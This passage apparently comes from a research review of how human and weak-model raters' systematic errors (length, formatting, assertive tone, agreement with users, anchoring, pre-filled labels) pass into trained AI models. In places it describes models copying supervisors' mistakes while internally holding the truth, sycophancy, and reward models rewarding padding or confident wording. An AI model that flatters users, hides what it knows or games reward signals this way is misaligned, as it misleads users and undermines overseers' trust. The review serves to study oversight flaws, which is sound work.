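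The type of error also affected whether and when students began to overfit. Students trained on a weak model's mistakes typically improved for a while before they began to learn the errors. When the errors were on the longest prompts, students started overfitting much sooner. These errors are easy to fit because a model can detect a prompt's length without understanding the question. When labels were flipped at random, students often kept improving throughout training.

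In the most extreme test, the researchers made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the supervisor's answer and asked what the student thought. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the extra term for confidence, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046. This supports the human-simulator argument when the supervisor is this easy to predict. Real raters don't write their future labels into the prompt, so a model has to infer their mistakes from clues in the item.

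### Do larger models copy more?

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though the larger students had more capacity to fit those mistakes and the researchers did not stop training early. If more capable models are better at predicting errors, we would expect the opposite. One possible reason for the result is that a small model's errors are hard for another model to fit from a limited amount of fine-tuning data.

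The researchers warned against relying on this result. Their students had never learned to imitate small language models, whereas future models will have trained on vast amounts of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. A large model may therefore copy human errors more easily than the errors in the experiment. If so, the experiment makes weak supervision look safer than it is.

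A more recent experiment shows that larger models can copy more. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, fine-tuned three sizes of Flan-T5, a family of small language models, on labels from three simulated raters. One rater was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%. Each labelled a separate part of the data, so if the parts were equal, about 63% of the labels were wrong. One task asked which of two answers to a question about everyday physics was right:

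| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy after training on correct labels | Accuracy after training on the simulated raters' labels |
|---|---|---|
| 80 million | 52.9% | 51.1% |
| 250 million | 67.7% | 46.3% |
| 780 million | 77.8% | 26.3% |

The largest model picked the wrong answer almost three-quarters of the time, which it could do only because it could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The smallest model knew too little about the questions to pick the wrong answer consistently.

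A knowledgeable model could easily express the error in this experiment by finding the right answer and choosing the other one. The mistakes of a small language model may not follow such a simple rule. How much a student copies therefore depends on how the error relates to what the student knows, as well as on model size. Raters would not realistically be wrong on 90% of a whole dataset, but most raters could be wrong on a particular kind of item, such as questions about a popular myth.

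A model may also repeat an error while keeping information that would correct it. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a simple linear classifier on the internal features of their student models. The classifier's average accuracy was 72% before the students had trained on the task and 78% after they had trained on weak labels. The 78% was noticeably higher than the accuracy of the students' own answers after the same training. Training on weak labels had thus made the truth easier to extract, even though the students' answers didn't fully reflect it. This is close to the situation in the vault, where the system has the information but training has not led it to report it.

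### Supervisors that rely on a misleading clue

Many systematic errors come from relying on a clue that usually accompanies the right answer but isn't the reason for it. Cows often stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier may identify the animal by its background. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* examines what a stronger student model learns from a weaker model that relies on such clues. Its theory and experiments focus on what share of each model's training data consists of exceptions, such as cows in a desert.

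According to the theory, a student with enough data always improves on its supervisor if both train on the same share of exceptions. If the shares differ, the improvement tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and it can disappear no matter how many items the supervisor labels. For example, if 40% of the supervisor's training items are exceptions but only 10% of the student's are, the student ends up worse than its supervisor when the clue separates exceptions from other items sharply enough.

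The researchers tested this on four image datasets, using pretrained models and training only the final layer. When the supervisor had seen few exceptions, the student gained most from data with equally few. Adding exceptions until they made up half of the student's data reduced the gain. This is a problem for developers, because balancing the data is a standard remedy for such biases. The gain probably shrank because the supervisor is least reliable on exceptions, so a balanced set contains more of its mistakes.

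As a remedy, the researchers trained the student a second time, using only the items on which it was most confident and imposing a smaller penalty for confident disagreement with the label. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. Nobody has to mark which items are exceptions. However, the supervisors were image models, and nobody has shown that the method works with raters who rely on clues such as an answer's length.

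### Learning which labels to trust

Other recent methods target the third premise by keeping harmful labels out of training. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, train a classifier to recognise questions the student can already answer, and use the student's own answers as labels for those. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) deals with supervisors that must label unfamiliar kinds of items. The student has several supervisors and learns during training how much weight to give each.

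Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, estimate whether each label is correct. They train a small network on the supervisor's internal activations, the numbers it computes while answering, using questions with known answers. They then apply this network to questions from other benchmarks and train the student only on the labels with the highest scores. On five multiple-choice benchmarks of general knowledge, the average accuracies for the largest students were:

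| Student | Supervisor | Student before training | Trained on randomly chosen weak labels | Trained on trusted weak labels | Trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

About 98% of the trusted labels were correct, although the supervisors got roughly half the questions wrong. Selecting labels by the supervisor's own confidence worked less well for both students, since a supervisor can be confidently wrong. The network also did worse when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

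A developer couldn't apply the method directly to human raters, because they don't supply activations. The developer could do something comparable by training a model, on some items that have reference answers, to predict rater error from the item, the label and perhaps the rater's behaviour.

Filtering also tends to keep easy items, which creates the same problem as in the vault example, where people can give reliable answers only in simple cases. Burns and colleagues tested this separately by fine-tuning models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than the ones in training. On the hardest puzzles, which a weak supervisor would be most likely to get wrong, they did about as well as before fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

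### Real human errors and current language models

The image studies used real human mistakes but small classifiers. Most of the language-model experiments used mistakes made by other models or created by researchers. A few studies come closer to combining human errors with language models.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) studies systems that decide which meaning a word has in a sentence, such as whether "bank" means a river bank or a savings bank. These systems commonly train on SemCor, texts in which people labelled the meanings of words. The researchers had a leading language model relabel SemCor and retrained three standard systems on the new labels, changing nothing else. Accuracy rose by several points on test sets that had not been relabelled. Flaws in the original labels had evidently reduced the systems' accuracy, but the study used the current language model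 to correct the labels, not to learn from them.

Ghiasvand and colleagues fine-tuned language models on real crowd labels. In one task, workers judged whether comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages were personal attacks. The researchers used labels from the 150 workers who agreed most with the reference labels and the 150 who agreed least. With ordinary fine-tuning, a 250-million-parameter model reached 84.6% accuracy, compared with 96.3% when it was trained on correct labels. When training also estimated each worker's reliability and gave less weight to unreliable workers, accuracy rose to 93.5%.

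The choice of workers made the labels unusually bad, and Flan-T5 is far smaller than current models. The lower accuracy also doesn't show that the model learned particular human mistakes, because random errors can reduce accuracy. Weighting the raters made almost no difference on a dataset of emotions labelled by trained raters of similar quality. The method can discount a rater who is worse than the others, but it cannot detect a mistake they all make.

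Burns and colleagues suggested checking their results by having eight- and nine-year-old children supervise the strongest available models. No one seems to have published an experiment that does this, or one that trains a current language model on real raters' errors and measures which ones it repeats on new items. Such a test would need human labels, reliable reference answers and some items left out of training, as in Lim and colleagues' study. It would also need enough items of each kind to show whether the model learned a mistake from the raters or would have made it anyway.

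## Length, formatting and confident tone

Some rating errors are caused by the text of the answer. A rater notices that an answer is long or sounds certain, and judges it better than it is. A model in training receives the same text, so it can usually detect the cause. Four such preferences are easy to confuse:

- A length preference favours the answer with more words, whatever the extra words add.
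- A formatting preference favours headers, lists and bold type over the same content in plain paragraphs.
- A preference for fluent or assertive wording favours text that reads easily or sounds certain. The two can come apart, since "It might rain tomorrow" is fluent without being assertive.
- An agreement preference favours answers that endorse an opinion the rater has stated, or one stated by the user whose place the rater is taking.

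The preferences overlap in real answers. Long answers have room for more lists, and an answer that endorses the user's opinion may also hedge less. Much of the research is therefore about separating these preferences.

### Ease of reading and judged truth

Long before people rated AI models, psychologists found that people were slightly more likely to judge a statement true if it was easy to read. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. Students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance and the others at chance level, although the colour of the text was irrelevant to whether a statement was true. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard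 deviations.

Schwarz's explanation in *On Judgments of Truth & Beauty* is that text that is easy to process feels familiar, and that people tend to believe familiar claims because they assume many others believe them too. He cites a study by Matthew McGlone and colleagues in which people found a saying more believable when it rhymed than when it made the same point without rhyming.

These experiments make a fluency bias in raters plausible. But judging a one-line statement in coloured type is very different from comparing two long answers, so the size of the bias has to be measured on answers from AI models.

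### Length and formatting in user votes

Much of the evidence on length and formatting comes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Researchers dispute how carefully visitors vote, but the large number of votes makes small effects measurable. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, published in 2024 by the group that then ran the site, adds style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

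P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here β is the overall strength of the model that wrote the answer. Each z is a difference in style between the two answers, in length or in the number of headers, lists or bold passages. Each γ gives the weight of that difference in the votes. For length, the difference is

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

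which LMSYS then rescales so that the weights are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) differ by 0.02 before rescaling, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33.

LMSYS fitted the formula three times, with different features included:

| Style feature | Weight with all four features | Weight with formatting only | Weight with length only |
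|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

If one unit after rescaling is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer that is one unit longer wins 56% of votes between equally strong models, and an answer with one more unit of lists wins 50.8%. The weight of lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 once the formula included length, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contain them. Adding formatting to the formula hardly changed the weight of length.

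Even these modest effects changed the ranking of models. With all four features controlled, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The weights were similar a year later. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025) added emoji and emotional tone to the formula, using a language model to classify the tone. Length had a weight of 0.238, and no formatting feature reached 0.03. Cheerfulness also seems to help. Arena found that answers with a "very positive" tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that figure isn't adjusted for length or for which models wrote the answers, and tone had small weights in the formula.

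Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar comparison inside a chat application, where users occasionally saw two answers mid-conversation and could choose one or declare a tie. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. A lack of education is unlikely to explain this preference for longer answers, because almost nine in ten users had attended university.

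OpenAI's o3 often returned text without Markdown, the markup that produces headers and lists, and the application displayed that text without adding any formatting. Controlling for formatting raised o3 from ninth place to fifth.

### When length is a fair sign of completeness

These figures don't prove that anyone made an error, because both platforms ask users which answer they prefer, and someone who prefers more detail is not mistaken. Longer answers may also be better. In LMSYS's example, writing out the steps of a reasoning problem lengthens the answer and can make it more accurate.

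Stronger models may also write longer answers. If so, raw win rates such as Scale AI's overstate the preference for length, because some of the longer answers won on their substance. The LMSYS formula avoids this problem by including each model's strength, but it can't rule out that a given model's longer answers also have more substance.

Suppose a developer shows raters pairs of answers about treating a burn and asks which one lists every step. In each pair, one answer leaves out a step, and in 70% of pairs the complete answer is the longer one. A rater who doesn't know the steps does best to pick the longer answer. About 30% of her labels will be wrong, but if she guessed at random, about 50% would be.

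The same habit is a bias if she does know the steps. Once she has checked that both answers contain all of them, she has no reason to call the longer one more complete. The habit is also a bias if she lets length outweigh an omission she has noticed.

Picking the longer answer can be a sound rule for a rater at first but stop working after training. If a language model learns from the rater's labels to pad its answers, the complete answer may be the longer one in only 50% of new pairs, which makes the rule no better than tossing a coin.

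An experiment that changes only length can separate some of these cases. A researcher lengthens an answer without adding information and asks raters to choose between the two versions. Any preference for the longer version can't be due to extra content. If raters choose the longer answer in 65% of ordinary pairs and 55% of padded pairs, the gaps in Bradley-Terry score are 0.62 and 0.20. Roughly a third of the preference is then a response to length itself, and the rest is a response to things that usually come with it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses similar edited pairs to compare reward models with people.

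It is hard to change only the length of an answer. Padding often adds repetition, which raters dislike, so experiments may underestimate their preference for length. Shortening an answer may remove examples or warnings that raters value for good reason, which would make experiments overestimate that preference.

The experiment also can't show that relying on length is a bad rule overall. A rater who can't recognise padding may be using a cue that works well on ordinary answers, and the researcher has constructed pairs on which it fails. To find out whether the rater relies on length too much, the researcher would need reference answers for ordinary items, to compare how strongly length sways the rater with how well it predicts the right label. The effect of length still matters to a developer even if the rater is reasoning well, because RLHF rewards anything that raises the score, including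 padding.

### Confident wording and missed errors

Error is easier to distinguish from taste when raters answer a factual question, because a rater who misses a factual error is wrong regardless of which style they prefer. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowd workers whether answers contained factual errors and told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

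The researchers had several language models write 1,500 answers that summarised news articles, described products or explained how to do things. Except in a baseline group, they added a hidden instruction to be cautious and uncertain, to be authoritative and persuasive, or to use simple or complex language. Separate groups of workers looked for errors, scored overall quality, and rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The assertiveness and complexity ratings confirmed that the instructions had changed the style as intended.

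To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. These are the shares of answers marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Style | Marked by crowd workers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two columns run in opposite directions. Crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most.

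The workers' column is stronger evidence than the researchers' because it covers all the answers. If the researchers divided their 300 answers evenly among the five styles, their percentages correspond to only about 6, 12 and 14 answers with errors. The researchers also knew what they were testing. So the true error rate may not rise with assertiveness as steeply as the table suggests. But even if it were the same for every style, workers would still be missing more errors in assertive answers.

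The instructions changed more than the tone. Models told to be cautious refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% at baseline, and their remaining answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. This probably explains why the researchers found fewer errors in cautious answers. It also makes the workers' results more striking, since they marked more errors in answers that made fewer claims.

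Ease of reading doesn't explain the results well. Complex language is harder to process, so raters should trust it less under the fluency theory. But complex answers scored slightly higher for quality than the baseline, and raters marked factual errors about as often in both. Hosking and colleagues suggest that people infer knowledge and intelligence from the way someone speaks, as studies of accents have found. They present their results as evidence about assertiveness, but the evidence for a separate fluency bias in ratings of AI answers is weaker.

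In a further test, some workers saw an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. They correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as factually wrong more often than other answers, even though the truth of a statement doesn't depend on the prompt. Workers who dislike an answer may therefore see errors that aren't there, just as they miss errors in answers that impress them.

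Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. Assertiveness may have raised the quality scores, but raters may also describe an answer as assertive because it is good. In an earlier experiment in the same study, factual errors lowered the quality score much less than refusals did. A reward model trained on such scores would learn a fairly weak penalty for factual errors and possibly a bonus for sounding sure.

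### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether raters reward sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. They took 15,000 preference labels from HH-RLHF, a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. The language model GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more authoritative or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted the formula

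P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

where φ is 1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and α is the weight of that feature.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer raters chose, though authoritativeness was stronger in some versions of the analysis. With other features equal, the strongest predictors changed an answer's chance of being chosen by up to about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance. The features included conciseness but not length itself, so some of these effects may partly reflect length.

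Preferring answers that agree with the user isn't always an error, because many user beliefs are true. Sharma and colleagues therefore wrote prompts in which the user states one of 266 misconceptions. Crowd workers chose between an answer that corrected the user and explained why, and a persuasive answer that agreed. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

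These workers were not the users who held the belief, and they couldn't look anything up, so the test measures whether raters can tell a correction from a persuasive falsehood. Measuring whether people favour answers that agree with their own opinions would require the users themselves to rate the answers.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) comes closer to this by comparing three datasets. Arena's voters wrote the prompts themselves. In HH-RLHF, crowd workers were asked to choose as if they had written the prompts. Community Alignment collects choices from raters in five countries to study differences in values. A language model scored how much each answer agreed with the user and classified the user's claims into categories such as valid, invalid and contested.

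The preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of HH-RLHF comparisons, equally agreeable in 39.6% and less agreeable in 24.9%. The margin is the first figure minus the last, or 10.6 points:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
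| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The effect is larger when pairs with equally agreeable answers are excluded. Among the remaining pairs, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data only weakly support the idea that raters generally reward flattery. Much of the preference for agreement concerns valid claims, where agreeing is right. The exception is Arena, where the margin was largest for invalid claims about morals and relationships. An agreement bias would be expected there, since the voters had made the claims themselves. But the margins aren't adjusted for length or tone, and some rows may be based on little more than a hundred comparisons.

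People may not notice this bias in themselves. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. AISI suggests giving more weight to confident raters to correct some errors, but this would be unlikely to help here if raters are most confident in answers that agree with them.

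A model's sycophancy doesn't prove that its raters were biased, either. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three openly documented models, using three tests. In all nine comparisons, the models already had at least 92% of their later sycophancy score before they were trained on preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average. Sharma and colleagues had likewise found that Anthropic's Claude 2 was sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. They add that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out, which didn't happen. Raters may therefore contribute by failing to penalise sycophancy that the model already has.

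### How easily a model can learn these preferences

Length meets all three conditions for a learnable error. A reward model receives the whole answer, so it can detect its length. The preference had the same direction on both platforms and almost the same weight in Arena's 2024 and 2025 analyses. Length is also a simple feature. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, models began to overfit much sooner when the wrong labels fell on the longest prompts.

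The preference has exceptions. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length only until repetition became a problem. In August 2025, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes in ordinary chat, and Arena stopped controlling for style by default on its search leaderboard. These exceptions offer little protection, because a model can also detect repetition and recognise a search question, so it can learn to write at the length raters like best for each kind of prompt.

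A model can detect formatting as easily as length if the developer keeps the markup in the training data. The weights from Arena suggest that raters' bias toward formatting is weaker than their bias toward length, so the model has less bias to learn.

Scale AI found that users favoured answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the delay as a sign of careful thought. A reward model trained on the text can't learn this preference directly, because the delay isn't part of the text. But if slow answers also tend to be long, the model may mistake the preference for slow answers for a preference for long ones, and learn to favour length more than users do.

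To detect agreement, a model has to compare the answer with what the user said, which is harder than counting words but well within the ability of current language models. It is less certain that raters' preference for agreement is consistent enough to learn, since it varied between datasets and even reversed for some kinds of claim. What a model learns will therefore depend on the mix of data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model could learn to favour agreement even from accurate labels. If most user claims in the data are valid, raters are right to prefer agreement, and the model may extend the pattern to false claims. Opinions that raters never state are harder to learn, because the model can pick up only their average effect. Training can also strengthen a preference for agreement, according to work summarised in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026).

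Assertiveness has no simple measure like a word count. Adding "as far as anyone knows" to "The bridge is safe" could be a sensible warning or an empty habit. Hosking and colleagues relied on human ratings and used an automatic measure of sentiment as a rough substitute.

There is little sign that any model has had trouble recognising an assertive tone. In an experiment by Hosking and colleagues, a single sentence of instruction was enough to make models more or less assertive, including one with only 6 billion parameters, so they could already distinguish the two styles. In 2023, GPT-4's labels for authoritativeness helped predict what raters would choose. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which had been through RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality scores. They treat this as preliminary because the models differed in other ways. A direct test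 would train reward models of several sizes on the same labels and compare how soon each begins to favour assertive answers.

Assertiveness is hard to measure, which is a bigger obstacle for people who want to remove the bias. LMSYS could control for length and formatting because a program can count them, but any advantage from sounding certain remained in the models' strength scores, where it looks like better content. Checking whether claims are true avoids the need to measure tone, and in July 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as votes.

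## Anchoring, order and suggested answers

An answer's length and tone influence raters, and so do things outside the answer, such as a number on the screen, the item they scored just before, or a label that a model has already filled in.

Anchoring pulls a rater's score towards a value she saw first, such as a colleague's 90 out of 100. Position bias makes her favour an answer because it appears first, or because it appears second, on the screen. A contrast effect occurs when an excellent answer makes the next one look worse, and assimilation occurs when it makes the next one look better. Automation bias is the tendency to go along with a machine too readily. It leads to errors of commission, where she follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where she misses a problem that the machine didn't flag (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026).

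A score suggested by a machine can act as both advice and an anchor. An anchor can influence people even when it is obviously uninformative, while advice only influences those who think it is informative.

### The original experiment

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in their 1974 paper *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. Subjects first said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got the number 10, and 45 in the group that got 65. Paying subjects for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

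People also anchor on their own unfinished work. When high school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, their median estimate was 2,250. For the same numbers in ascending order, it was 512. The right answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that students multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted too little from there. A rater who forms a view from an answer's opening paragraph could make the same mistake.

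Unlike the wheel, suggestions in labelling work are usually informative. If a rater is right 70% of the time and the suggesting model 90%, she will be right more often if she accepts every suggestion than if she relies on her own judgement. Moving towards a suggestion is therefore not an error in itself.

### Anchored scores and pre-filled labels

In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020), 77 crowd workers rated chatbot replies for readability and coherence on an open-ended scale. About half the workers also saw a standard reply with a stated value of 100. When workers scored both qualities on one screen, the standard raised the mean rating from 58.9 to 72.9, about a third of the way to 100. When they scored one quality at a time, it raised the mean from 61.3 to 69.0.

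Part of this shift may be legitimate, because a score of 60 on an open-ended scale has no fixed meaning until something sets the unit, and the standard reply did that. Workers saw the reply's text and its number together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the number. Agreement among workers also mostly rose, which a developer could easily mistake for better judgement.

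Pre-filled labels are a stronger test, because the label is either right or wrong. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, studied grammatical labelling, in which a rater marks for each word which other word it depends on and how. Their five raters were students with months of training. For each of 360 sentences, one student labelled from scratch and another reviewed the result. Two more students corrected the output of two automatic parsers, Turbo and RBG, without being told where it came from. This gave three sets of reference labels, and the researchers scored both parsers against each set:

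| Parser | Score on human-based labels | Score on corrected Turbo output | Score on corrected RBG output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo | 82.3% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| RBG | 82.1% | 84.9% | 87.9% |

The parsers were equally good on the human-based labels, but each beat the other on labels that had started as its own output. A fifth student then ranked the competing labels without knowing their sources. Where the human-based and parser-based labels differed, the student preferred the human-based ones 57–64% of the time. This rose to 74–85% where a reviewer had approved a parser's label that disagreed with both the other parser and the human-based version. So the reviewers had approved real errors despite their training.

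Pre-filling can make annotation faster and more consistent without making the labels worse. Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023) found this in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, on a similar task with a highly accurate parser.

*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) is also fairly reassuring. Students labelled the stance of tweets about pandemic measures. Those who saw suggestions from a fixed model matched the experts' label on 91% of test tweets, compared with 71% for those who saw none. This comparison overstates the benefit of suggestions, because the test tweets came from the same 200 expert-labelled tweets that the researchers had used to build the model, and 97% of the suggestions on them were right. The students accepted 73% of suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, so they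 did not grow more trusting with time, which is better evidence that they kept thinking.

### Order on the screen and in the queue

Human raters seem to have only a small position bias. Raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a set of preference labels, favoured the second answer by a margin of 5.1%, but this may not be bias, since stronger models may have written more of the second answers. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) used randomly ordered data, which rules out that explanation. People chose the second answer almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. *PARIKSHA* (2024) tested position bias more directly by repeating a tenth of the comparisons with the answers swapped, and human raters were over 90% consistent on average.

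The previous item can matter more. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, fitted the formula

score = β₀ + β₁ × (previous score) + β₂ × (reference score) + noise

If raters judge each item on its merits, β₁ is zero. A positive value means assimilation, and a negative value means either contrast or the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of identical labels is due to end.

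For yes-or-no labels, the researchers used a version of the formula that predicts the odds. In a task about which of two events happened first, β₁ was −0.57 among the more accurate workers, so a label that had a 50% chance after the opposite label had only a 36% chance after the same one. Machine translations, by contrast, scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a bad one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers only reduced this difference to 0.12, because they had all seen the translations in the same order.

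The effect on translation scores weakened as reliable workers got further into the task, which suggests that they were still settling on a scale at the start. However, Mathur and colleagues found no significant effect among good workers who rated the emotions in news headlines. Similar patterns also occur outside labelling. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) cites court rulings and loan reviews in which each decision tends to go against the one before.

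### "Bias in the Loop"

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on suggestions in labelling. The 2,784 participants, recruited online, checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. On each screen, they saw a table and a value "according to the AI", and judged whether the value was correct. In fact, the researchers had written the values themselves to control where the errors fell.

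Everyone saw ten tables. The researchers varied three things at random, which made eight groups:

- Participants who called a value wrong either had to type in the right one or didn't.
- The first three values were either all right or all wrong.
- Participants either could or couldn't win a small bonus for being in the most accurate tenth.

Only the last seven tables counted towards the results. Four of them carried a wrong value and three a right one.

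Having to type in a correction made people object less often. They left more wrong values uncorrected, which the researchers call a weak tendency to save work, but they also rejected fewer right values. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though there was no clear difference after adjustment for other factors. The extra work apparently made people more reluctant to object without making them worse at telling right from wrong. One difficult table may have helped their accuracy, since only 21% of participants recognised its value as correct, and people who were reluctant to object were more likely to accept it.

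Early mistakes had no lasting effect. People who started with three wrong values accepted and rejected later values at about the same rates as people who started with three right ones. The researchers suggest that participants either already had firm beliefs about AI or judged each value afresh. Three examples may also be too few to build or destroy trust, and the task ended after seven more tables.

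The bonus made no meaningful difference either. The best predictor of performance was the participant's attitude to AI, which 1,230 of them had reported in a survey a week earlier. Those who liked AI more left more of its errors uncorrected. These attitudes were not randomly assigned, so something else about these people could explain the link.

Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented values and about 77% of values copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot.

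### Why other studies find stronger reliance

Doctors in some experiments relied on suggestions far more. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% and 45.5% of the time, respectively.

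Reliance was also strong in a labelling task with no single right answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowd workers mark the themes in quotes from community conversations, such as people's reasons for getting vaccinated. Without suggestions, the majority of workers chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. When workers saw GPT-4's labels first, the majority chose 81–87% of them. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not notably change how helpful they found them.

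Differences in study design explain much of the contrast with *Bias in the Loop*. Schroeder and colleagues compared workers who saw suggestions with workers who saw none. In *Bias in the Loop* every participant saw suggestions, so its "weak tendency" is the effect of extra typing, and the total effect of the suggestions is unknown. Participants may have missed the rule-based errors because they trusted the AI, or because they would have misread those tables even without suggestions.

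Checking was also easier than it is for a mammogram or the theme of a conversation, because participants could look up the suggested number in the table on the same screen. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that the difficulty of verifying a machine's output may contribute to automation bias. The fall from 82% to 31% in *Bias in the Loop* fits this, though harder errors would also be harder to catch without a suggestion.

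The timing of the advice probably matters as well. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people made an identification before seeing the AI's advice. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%.

Trust built up beforehand is a less certain explanation. The first ten suggestions in the mammogram study were all correct, compared with at most three in *Bias in the Loop*. But every radiologist saw those ten, so the study can't show what effect they had.

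Some of the movement towards GPT-4's labels may have been improvement. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) rechecked routine human labels and found that raters had often missed about half the cases of a category, and that a language model had caught some of the missed cases. In the study by Schroeder and colleagues, the theme "Basing decisions on data" rose from 4 quotes to 19 when workers saw suggestions. There were no reference answers, so it is unknown how many of the extra 15 were errors.

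### Which anchors a model can learn

A model can learn any of these errors only if the cause of the error is in its input. A reward model normally receives the prompt and the answers, but not each answer's position on the screen.

Suppose that the 5.1% margin in *HelpSteer2-Preference* is entirely position bias. Raters then choose the second of two equally good answers about 52.5% of the time, which adds about 0.1 to the second answer's Bradley-Terry score. If answer A is truly better than B by 1 on this scale, raters choose A 75.0% of the time when it comes second and 71.1% when it comes first. If the order is random, the bias becomes noise, and a reward model trained on these choices fits the average rate of 73.1%, which gives a gap of 0.998 instead of 1.

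The effect on the reward model depends on whether the developer shuffles the order of the answers. If the newer model's answer always appears second, it gets the bonus of 0.1 every time, and the reward model can learn to favour the newer model's style.

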